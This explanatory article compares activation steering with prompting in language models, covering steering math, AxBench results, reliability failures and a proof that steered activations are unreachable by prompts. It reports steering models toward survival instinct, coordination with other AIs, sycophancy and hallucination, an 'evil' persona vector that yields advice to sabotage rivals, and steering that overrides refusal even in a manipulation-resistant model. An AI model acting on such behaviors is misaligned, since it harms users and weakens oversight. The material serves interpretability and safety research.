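# When activation steering outperforms prompting

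## What prompting and activation steering change in a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, the software around it picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. One way to get a different kind of answer, such as a politer one or one in Spanish, is to retrain the network, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Prompting and activation steering are lighter methods that leave the weights unchanged. Prompting changes only the text the model reads, while activation steering changes the numbers the model computes along the way, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers at one point in the calculation. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes steering as a form of model adaptation, alongside prompting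 and fine-tuning (further training on examples). It describes steering's effects as local and reversible, since the original model returns when the operator stops adding the numbers.

Prompting outperforms activation steering in most general comparisons, but researchers have reported that steering does better in some cases, such as when a concept has to stay out of the answer or a trait should show only slightly. Judging those reports requires some knowledge of what each method does inside the model and how the results are scored.

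### One request through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Given a request such as "Describe a rainy day," the software first cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through the layers, and a token's vector at a given layer is its activation there.

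Each layer does two jobs. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the activation at "day" comes to hold something about "rainy". A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

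*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this persistence because it adds a vector to the sum partway through the model, and later layers read that vector along with the model's own contributions.

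After the final layer, the model turns the activation at the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation at the next position.

A prompt acts at the bottom of this stack. If the operator writes "Answer cheerfully" before the request, the model has extra tokens to process, and later tokens draw on them through attention. Text that the operator places before the conversation is called the system prompt. A prompt can also include in-context examples, which demonstrate the wanted behavior. A steering vector acts partway up the stack, on tokens that are already there. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe prompting as adding token representations and steering as modifying existing ones, with attention spreading the effect of both.

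A prompt also changes activations, but indirectly. To measure the change, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, take an answer the model wrote under an extra instruction, compute the answer's activations with and without that instruction, and take the difference. This difference is, in effect, the steering that the prompt produced, although its strength varies greatly from token to token.

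Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked how complicated the change a prompt makes to a model's activations is. They gave six models, three of which also take images, the same material under two different instructions, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?" The activations differed very little in the early layers and more with depth. Simple geometric maps accounted for much of the difference. The simplest is a translation, which shifts every activation by the same amount, as a steering vector does. Cheng and Kriegeskorte then substituted the mapped activations into the running model. Translation moved the model's answers toward those it gives under the other instruction, but only a richer map that also mixes the dimensions came close to restoring the internal arrangement that the instruction produces. Adding a single vector therefore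 reproduces only part of a prompt's effect.

Zhu and Zhu prove a compatible result for a single attention head. If the surrounding activations are held fixed and the weights meet a certain condition, there is a vector that can steer one token to give the same output as adding one token to the prompt. The match becomes harder to maintain as the prompt grows, and they do not extend the claim to a whole model.

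How much a prompt can do also depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given "Describe a rainy day." it may well continue with a second writing exercise, as a schoolbook would. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests. Meta released Llama 2 in both forms and trained the Chat version to adapt its replies to the system prompt. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) says this training is why prompting is the standard way to control models. Steering can work without instruction-following, provided that some direction in the activations affects the trait. A comparison of prompting and steering can therefore give different results on a base model and on its instruction-tuned version.

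### The steering operation

In its usual form, steering replaces an activation h with

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a list of numbers the same length as h that gives the direction of the change. The steering coefficient α sets the size of the change. A positive α pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative α pushes it away.

A popular way of finding v is difference-in-means. The researcher runs texts with the trait and texts without it through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each group, and subtracts:

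v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the trait is cheerfulness. Two cheerful texts, one about the weather and one about cooking, give the activations (4, 1) and (4, 5). Two gloomy texts on the same topics give (1, 1) and (1, 5). The cheerful mean is (4, 3) and the gloomy mean is (1, 3), so their difference, v, is (3, 0). The topic changes the second number by the same amount in both groups, so its effect cancels out when the means are subtracted.

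Suppose a new text has the activation (1, 2). With α = 1 it becomes (4, 2), which is as cheerful as the cheerful examples and unchanged in topic. With α = −1 it becomes (−2, 2). With α = 3 it becomes (10, 2), which is so far from the examples that its effect on the later layers is unpredictable. The steering vector also depends on the choice of examples. If every cheerful text had been about cooking and every gloomy one about the weather, the means would have been (4, 5) and (1, 1), and v would have been (3, 4). Steering with that vector would add food to the text as well as cheerfulness.

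In a real model, no single number represents cheerfulness, and v is spread across all the numbers in the activation. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings and lists counterexamples.

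In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of the insult it produced without steering. In GPT-2-XL, a small base model, adding a wedding vector at its most effective layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

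One pair is a noisy sample, however. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and once in the letter of the other answer, and the researchers recorded the activation at that letter. Because the rest of the text was identical, differences in topic were unlikely to affect the vector. Researchers can also train v directly on sample answers, take it from a classifier that detects the trait, or pick a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many features.

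### What the operator has to choose

Prompting a model involves choosing words, while steering it involves choosing a layer, a set of token positions and a coefficient for the steering vector. A poor choice of any of these three can spoil the result.

Panickssery and colleagues found the best layer to steer by testing every layer. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Turner and colleagues also say that middle layers generally work best, but this is only a rough rule, since their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48.

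Researchers differ more in which token positions they steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector at chosen positions in the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the prompt. Zhu and Zhu tested short interventions that start at the prompt's last token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

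The coefficient causes the most trouble. Panickssery and colleagues had to restrict its range because both human readers and the model that graded the text found that large values made it worse. A good value for one model also can't be carried over to another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that activations differ in typical size between layers and between models. A vector of length 5 is a large change to an activation of length 10 but a small one to an activation of length 100. The paper proposes reporting the size of the change relative to the typical activation at that layer, and choosing the coefficient with the largest effect among those that keep lost capability within a set limit.

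How well steering works also depends on the text from which the researcher collects the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only this source in three instruction-tuned models and found large changes in success. The best vectors came from activations just before the model produces the behavior, rather than from text in which the behavior has already appeared. A steering experiment may therefore fail because the vector was badly made, so a weak result for one vector is poor evidence about steering in general.

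Anyone who can use a model can prompt it, but steering requires reading and altering its activations as it runs, which only the developer or someone with the weights can do. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls prompting black-box control and steering white-box control. Most users of closed commercial models have only black-box control, and the experiments above all used open models, most of them small by current standards. The difference in computation matters little when choosing between the two methods. By Zhengxuan Wu's estimate, a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once a conversation reaches a few thousand tokens, and a steering vector adds even less.

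### How researchers score the two

A steered model that answers every question with the word "happy" shows the trait, but its answers are useless. A fair comparison with prompting has to measure the quality of the answers as well as how strongly they show the trait.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that much of the later work uses. Each method has to work a given concept into answers to ordinary requests, with 500 concepts for each layer tested. A second language model judges every answer, giving a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well the concept shows, how closely the answer relates to the request, and how fluent the text is. Wu and colleagues had tried a single overall rating, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the request. They scored fluency separately because a model can otherwise gain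 points with disconnected words that fit both the concept and the request.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. For scores a, b and c that is

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

and it counts as 0 if any score is 0. An answer with 2, 1 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. The ordinary average would be 1.33 for both, which would put fluent text on the right topic with no trace of the concept level with an answer that managed a little of everything.

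In one of their samples, the request was to explain natural selection, and the concept to express was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. With prompting, the model compared natural selection to a master artist working on a sculpture. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other criteria, for an overall score of 1.5. Steered with an SAE feature, the model began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described evolution as a well-attended event. That answer received 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. The judge's instructions score the request only on whether the answer is on topic, so an answer that is on topic but wrong can still get full marks.

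Researchers must also choose a coefficient, which sets the strength of steering, before they can score it. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept on ten requests, used half of the requests to pick the best strength, and reported the score on the other half. Without that split, a strength that did well by chance would inflate steering's score. Other researchers use different scales, and many report a separate score for coherence, a judge's rating of whether the text is fluent and makes sense.

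### What "outperforms" can mean

In the simplest sense, steering outperforms prompting when it produces more of the trait, regardless of what else happens to the text. Panickssery and colleagues measured the strength of a behavior in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat as the average probability of the answer that shows it. They combined a system prompt asking for the behavior with a steering vector at a coefficient of 1.

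| Behavior | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (flattering agreement) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
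| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The vector alone beat the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviors, and the two together beat the prompt alone on five. The scores are probabilities of a letter in a multiple-choice test, so they don't show how a longer answer would read. The last column shows what steering adds to a prompt, not whether steering alone beats prompting.

In a more demanding sense, steering outperforms prompting when it has a better effect at equal coherence. For example, a prompt might bring a trait to 60 out of 100 with coherence at 90, while a vector brings it to 80 with coherence at 40. If lowering the vector's coefficient until coherence returns to 90 reduces the trait to 45, the prompt is better. For most practical purposes, this is the comparison that matters. Heyman and Vandeputte compare methods this way, focusing on answers that remain highly coherent.

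In the remaining sense of "outperforms", steering achieves an effect that no prompt can. This is hard to establish, because the failure of one prompt doesn't show that every prompt would fail. The effect may be an internal state or an output, and either is prompt-reachable if some prompt can produce it in the unaltered model. An unreachable state can still lead to a reachable output, since quite different activations can produce the same sentence. Mishra and colleagues prove their result about states. Turner and colleagues had earlier hypothesized something similar about outputs. They suggested that a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might have no prompt that yields eloquent mathematics, while steering could perhaps activate both abilities at once.

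Researchers hold three broad views on how steering compares with prompting. Zhengxuan Wu argues that prompting is the default and that any steering method should first have to beat a simple prompt. A second view is that steering does something text cannot, because it puts the model into internal states that almost surely no prompt produces, according to a proof by Mishra and colleagues. A third view is that the better method depends on the behavior and the vector. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, prompting did better overall, but steering matched or beat it where the target behavior was at its most general.

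## The case for prompting as the default

In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu advises, "Always start with a simple (i.e., prompting) baseline." For a vector meant to make a model more cheerful, the baseline would be the instruction "Answer cheerfully" or, better, a carefully written version of it.

Part of Wu's argument is that steering saves almost no resources, although researchers often present it as a way to save them. A prompt uses very few to begin with, and someone has to store the steering vector and build it into the software that runs the model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which proposes a way to train steering vectors, cites Wu as its reason for always including a prompt in the comparison. In its example, the prompt tells the model to bring in programming constructs and data structures, and the user then asks how to make a cake.

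### The AxBench comparison

Most of the evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. They tested two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, steering the smaller at layer 10 or 20 and the larger at layer 20 or 31. For each of these four model and layer combinations, they took 500 concepts from published lists of SAE feature descriptions, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling".

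Each concept had 144 training examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary ones. The examples cost less than a cent per concept. The steering methods learned their vectors from them, except for the SAEs, whose features already existed.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the steering prompts, one for each concept. Its orders were to make the model refer to the concept even where that seemed out of context, and to add worked examples if they helped. This is a better prompt than a fixed template would give, but it got a single attempt, whereas Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of each vector. These are the average overall scores, out of 2:

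| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

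LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. LoReFT trains an edit to the activations that is more elaborate than adding one vector, and Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning too. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect the concept, and its weights serve as the steering vector. Prompting doesn't act at any particular layer, but it has two scores per model because each site has its own set of concepts.

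On the 9B model, prompting is far ahead of every other method. On the 2B model, it is roughly level with LoReFT, and ReFT-r1 is not far behind at layer 10. From the 2B to the 9B model at layer 20, prompting's score rose by 0.34 points and ReFT-r1's by only 0.12. Even on the 9B model, prompting earned little more than half of the available points. Working a random concept into an unrelated answer is an awkward task for any method.

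Wu and colleagues also tested whether the same directions could detect a concept in a text. They scored each method by the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Difference-in-means averaged 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, slightly above the 0.929 from asking GPT-4o-mini directly. Yet the probe was one of the worst ways to steer, which shows that a direction can be an excellent sign that a concept is present and still do very little to make the model write about it.

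ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, is the method Wu and colleagues invented to get both from one direction. Call that direction w. For each token's activation h, the method computes a detection value,

d = max(0, h · w)

where h · w multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then averages the k highest detection values in the text, calls that average m, and adds m times w to every activation:

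h' = h + mw

If the detection values are 0, 3, 5 and 0.2 and k is 2, then m is 4. Training adjusts w so that the model, with this addition, becomes more likely to produce the example answers that contain the concept. A penalty on the remaining detection values keeps w from responding to every token. After training, the operator adds αw like any other steering vector. Difference-in-means finds its vector by averaging activations. Training the vector on what the model writes instead nearly doubled the score at layer 20 of the 9B model, from 0.322 to 0.630, but this is still under 60% of the prompt's score.

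Prompting has also mostly outperformed steering in later benchmarks. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* covers personality, sentiment and language features, scored from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B, a prompt without examples averaged 3.10, the best of the trained steering vectors 2.56, and difference-in-means 1.98. The order was the same on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A method by Heyman and Vandeputte that varies the steering strength from token to token has since overtaken prompting on AxBench. But AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, loss of fluency and drifting off the topic. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added tests of mathematics, general knowledge, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same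 two Gemma models. No form of activation steering produced more of the concept than prompting without also doing more damage overall. On the 9B model, the token-by-token method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale. This result depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the side effects into one number, so an operator who cares about only one of them could reach a different conclusion.

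### Why prompts do well

The obvious reason to default to prompting is that developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, say that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair" for this reason. That is a reasonable complaint from someone studying what the directions inside a model can do, but not from an operator choosing a method, since the developer has already done the training.

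A prompt's effect also varies with the user's request and how much of the answer the model has written, while a fixed vector is applied with equal strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this mismatch by steering Llama-3.2-3B toward sycophancy and comparing its activations with those of the same model under a prompt. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the unsteered model's distance from the prompted one. The distance rose above 1 at the layer where they added a constant vector, and fell below 1 only in later layers, as the model partly absorbed the disturbance.

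In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B with an SAE feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing, which got full marks for the concept but 0 for relevance, and therefore 0 overall. In another, they used a feature for alcohol, and the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" but then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5. An instruction to mention China would at least have left the question about Montgomery in place.

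### Steering that pushes the wrong way

An average can also hide how much a vector's effect varies between inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues studied this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer. For each behavior, they used Panickssery and colleagues' method to make difference-in-means vectors from 250 questions, then tested them on 500 others. For each test question, they checked whether steering raised or lowered the model's preference for the answer that shows the behavior.

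Steering worked on average, but on about a third of the questions it moved the model's preference the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behavior to 50% for the least. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the material used to build the vector, with and without instructions and worked examples, and none clearly did better than the rest.

They found a geometric explanation. Difference-in-means averages many individual differences, one for each training question. The average represents them well if they all point in much the same direction. But if one question gives the difference (4, 1) and another gives (−2, 1), the average is (1, 1), which points partly against the second difference, so adding it can weaken the behavior on that question. Across the 36 behaviors, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the individual differences agreed more closely.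 It was also more reliable when activations with and without the behavior formed two clearly separate groups along the vector.

More training data would not make steering vectors reliable. With 200 or more training questions, vectors made from different samples of the same behavior were already almost identical. A longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple an operation for behaviors that the model doesn't represent along a single line.

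It is less clear how much this helps the case for prompting, because the experiment compares steering with no steering and doesn't measure how often an instruction would backfire on the same questions. It also covers only one older model, and it measures the preference between two answers instead of written text. It does show that a good average result doesn't guarantee that steering will work on the next request.

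### The reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

SAE features scored particularly poorly on AxBench, and several researchers have argued that the benchmark used the wrong ones. The feature descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs SAE features, and language models had written most of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that these descriptions often cover individual words and miss broader ideas, and that they partly caused the low scores.

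*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a pattern in the text from features that change what the model writes. A feature seldom does both. One feature in the smaller Gemma model responds to the word "primary", but turning it up only made the model repeat "school". Turning up another feature, which raises the probability of "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. To find features useful for steering, Arad and colleagues turn each one up during a short neutral prompt and check whether the words linked to it become more likely.

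Keeping only the features that did well on this check raised the SAE score on Gemma-2-9B to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. The check accounts for only part of the increase. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without it, the scores were already 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they had sampled different requests or because the judge is unstable. Dropping features also drops their concepts, so the new averages cover a selected group, while prompting's 1.075 and 1.072 are for the full set. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token, and also reports higher AxBench scores on three models. The relative gain was smallest on Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the three.

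Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the machine-written labels on SAE features with tags that users had given their own questions, such as "baseball". They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag but not in the others. They then applied a version of Arad and colleagues' check and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They tested each of these features at 20 strengths on 20 requests.

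With these labels, features from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, which scored 0.602 and 0.580 in AxBench. But Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new labels, which were easier. Prompting's score also rose with the new labels, and it stayed ahead. The gap nearly closed on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining difference came from steered answers being less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. Their method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

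The rebuttal therefore refutes the claim that SAE features are nearly useless for steering, but prompting still ranks above them.

### A benchmark built from descriptions

A more serious limit is that every concept in AxBench begins as an English phrase. GPT-4o-mini turns the phrase into a prompt, writes the training answers from the same phrase, and then judges the results against it. The prompt therefore states the target directly, while the vector has to be derived from examples that another model wrote to fit the phrase. This means AxBench can't test traits that people recognize but can't easily put into words.

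A judge that scores answers against a phrase can also penalize steering that has nearly worked. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a feature labeled "spain" and asked for a block of code. The model wrote the comment in the code in Spanish, and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. They found other similar answers, although a small trial with Danish students gave no clear sign that the judge favors one method over another.

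*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* criticizes AxBench for taking its concepts from SAE features instead of defining behaviors explicitly. But the paper's own behaviors are also written descriptions, and Yang and colleagues reuse AxBench's concept set. Agreement among the three benchmarks is therefore good evidence about targets that someone can describe in words, and much weaker evidence about other targets.

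AxBench's steering test also covers only increasing a concept in the output of instruction-tuned models, with no user trying to override the instruction. It uses only the best strength for each vector, so it doesn't measure whether an operator could get a mild or medium version of the trait. It doesn't test whether a model can keep a concept out of its answers either. Zhengxuan Wu grants that prompting is weak at this, because a user can write text that overrides an instruction not to mention something, and he points to RePS, a trained steering method that withstood such attacks.

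## The case that steering does what no prompt can

If steering can get results that no prompt can, it is useful even where prompts do better on average. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of this idea in *Activation Addition*, which they later retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They pointed out that telling a model to think step by step can greatly improve its answers, although the instruction adds no information about the problem. The model already had the ability, but the plain question didn't bring it out. They call this gap between what a model can do and what people know how to get from it an elicitation overhang. They suspected that steering could draw out a wider range of abilities than prompting.

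Their example of eloquent mathematics, which perhaps no prompt could produce, depends on how models learn. A model that predicts its training data accurately gives a low probability to any kind of text the data never contained. If the mathematicians in the data were all awkward writers, the model will predict awkward prose whenever the subject is mathematics. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) formalize a related idea in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat the model as a Bayesian predictor, for which a prompt is evidence about the task. From this they derive criteria for when an optimal prompt is possible and conclude that only tuning the weights can overcome some of prompting's limits.

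Turner and colleagues compared steering with a prompt on movie reviews, though they did not test eloquent mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to continue each review with the opposite sentiment. Steering turned positive reviews negative 39.5% of the time, against 26.5% for the prompt and 20.7% with neither. But the steered text had a perplexity of 29.2, compared with 17.9 for the prompted text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so higher values suggest less fluent writing. A method that combines the predictions of several models reached 42.3% with a perplexity of 16.7, so this task did not require steering.

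### The proof about internal states

Mishra and colleagues asked a narrower question that can be answered mathematically: given a steered activation, does any prompt produce the same activation in the unaltered model? They claim that the answer is no, and so the mapping from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that some activations can't be reached by any prompt.

The argument starts from the fact that text is discrete. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so all possible prompts could be numbered in a list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of length ten. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one activation. But activations are lists of real numbers, which vary continuously, and the ones that prompts can produce are scattered among the rest like the whole numbers on a line. A number drawn at random between 0 and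 10 is "almost surely" not whole, which means that exceptions exist but have a total probability of zero.

This comparison isn't yet a proof, because a steered activation isn't a random point. It depends on the model's weights, and so do the activations that prompts produce. Mishra and colleagues therefore build on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. For two prompts with activations r and r′, let

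D(Θ) = ‖r − r′‖²

where Θ stands for all the weights. D is the squared distance between the activations, and it is zero only when they coincide. In a transformer with smooth components, D is a real-analytic function, which means that it equals a power series around every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that takes up no volume, as x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1. It is therefore enough to find a single setting of the weights for which the two prompts give different activations. Random weights will then almost surely do so too, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a finite amount of ordinary training preserves this property.

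Mishra and colleagues add a steering vector v to the same argument. They take r to be the activation that the operator steers and r′ an activation from any other prompt, and define

G = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

Their first theorem assumes random weights and a random v. When v is 0, G equals D, so G can't be zero everywhere. For any single prompt, the steered activation therefore almost surely differs from r′. There are countably many prompts, so almost surely none of them matches the steered activation.

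Steering vectors used in practice aren't random, and the second theorem covers those computed by difference-in-means. Such a vector comes from the same weights as the activations it is added to, so a steered activation can exactly match a prompt's. For example, if v is prompt A's activation minus prompt B's, adding v to prompt B's activation gives prompt A's. To exclude this case, the theorem requires at least two examples with the trait and two without. It also assumes that some example with the trait differs in length from some example without it, and that no position holds the same token in every example of either group. Under these conditions, the steered activation again almost surely matches no prompt's.

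The theorem does not cover vectors made from a single pair, like Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate", although the obvious exception arises only when an operator steers the same prompt that supplied the vector. Mishra and colleagues believe that every practical set of examples meets the other two assumptions. This is doubtful for the assumption about shared tokens, because chat models usually put the same formatting tokens at the start of every prompt. But the proof seems to need that assumption only to exclude special coincidences, so a weaker version would probably be enough.

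In the third theorem, an adversary chooses v so that the steered activation exactly equals some prompt's activation. Such a vector always exists because the adversary can subtract the current activation from the target. At the next token, however, the activations of the steered and prompted runs almost surely differ again. A prompt would have to match the steered run at every token to imitate the whole answer.

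All three theorems concern an operator who adds the same vector at every token, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect varies from token to token. An operator who could add a different vector at each token, in every layer, could exactly copy any prompt's effect on the model's internal states. Prompts almost surely can't produce all the internal states that this kind of steering can.

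### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues illustrated their proof on three small instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. In one experiment, they added a vector for an "evil" persona at the middle layer while the model processed ten test questions, then tried to find a prompt that would produce the same activations.

They did this with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position and keeps the one whose activation matches the recorded one. It then holds that token fixed and repeats the search for each later position in turn. With a vocabulary of 100,000, recovering a ten-token prompt takes at most a million trials, while trying every combination would take 10^50.

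SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations. Mishra and colleagues then made it accept the nearest token at each position, even though the match was poor. This usually returned the original prompt word for word, and otherwise came close. One prompt asked for advice for someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. The unsteered model recommended clear goals, skills and a network, while the steered model advised against wasting time on mediocre people and suggested sabotaging rivals. The nearest prompt to the steered activations was still the career question, which produced only ordinary advice without steering. Stronger steering didn't bring the activations nearer to those of a different prompt.

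The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it looks. In an unaltered model, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so it has at most one possible value per token in the vocabulary, and a match would have been surprising. SipIt also searches only for prompts as long as the original. It therefore doesn't test the most obvious alternative to steering toward a persona, which is to put an instruction before the question, because the instruction makes the prompt longer.

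Other searches allowed longer prompts, and most used a vector that makes models refuse less. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 worked examples of the steered behavior before the question. As the number of examples grew, the Llama model began to behave similarly, but its activations moved away from the steered ones. They take this as evidence against the rival account that worked examples and steering coefficients both shift the same odds. An automatic prompt optimizer also found no match, and neither did a search over learned vectors placed before the prompt. The theorems don't cover these vectors because they need not correspond to any token.

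### What an unreachable state implies

In another test, Mishra and colleagues showed the small Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones.

A prompt can produce the same text as steering without reproducing the steered activation, because the model's final step discards most of the information in the activation. If "sabotage" has a score of 5 and "network" a score of 3, an operator who always takes the top token gets "sabotage", and would still get it if the scores were 4.8 and 3.1, so a whole region of activations leads to the same token. Having the model copy a text already in the prompt is a trivial way to obtain it, but it is enough to show that an unreachable state can have a reachable output. Mishra and colleagues write in one place that no real prompt exhibits the steered behavior, which is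 more than their theorems establish.

Their own experiments on refusal contain better evidence on this point. On most of the models they tested, a simple text-only method changed the behavior almost as often as steering did. The exception was a model specially trained to resist such manipulation. The text had no effect on it, while steering still worked in about nine cases out of ten. A different text might still work, but the result suggests that a real advantage for steering is more likely to be found in behavior trained to resist instructions than in the geometry of activations.

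The theorems also apply to vectors of any size. Adding a random vector of length 0.000001 to an activation almost surely turns it into one that no prompt can produce, although the model will normally write the same text as before. Useless vectors lead to unreachable states just as reliably as useful ones, so unreachability can't explain why steering works when it does.

The proof also assumes that activations are real numbers. Computers store them at limited precision, often 16 bits per number, and the proof does not extend to this case. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 2^17 tokens (about 131,000) and activations of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits. There are then 2^32,768 possible activations. There are more possible prompts of 1,928 tokens than that, so some different prompts must share an activation, which the theorem for real numbers almost surely excludes. This doesn't mean that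 a prompt can produce any particular steered activation. When Mishra and colleagues repeated their tests on a Llama model compressed to 4-bit numbers, they saw the same pattern as before, but they leave the theory of such models to future work.

They also leave open whether a prompt could come close to a steered state. For most purposes a near match would be as good as an exact one, since nearby activations usually lead to the same text. Zhu and Zhu bound the error for their match between one steered token and an extra prompt token in a single attention head. A vector built to match at one reading position also matches at a family of others. Outside this family, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. But the bound doesn't cover a full model, so it gives little indication of how close a prompt can get to a steered state there.

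These objections don't undermine the conclusion that Mishra and colleagues stress most, which is about safety testing. Researchers sometimes steer a model into bad behavior and infer that users could prompt it to behave the same way. They need separate evidence from prompts to support that inference.

### Which outputs prompts can reach

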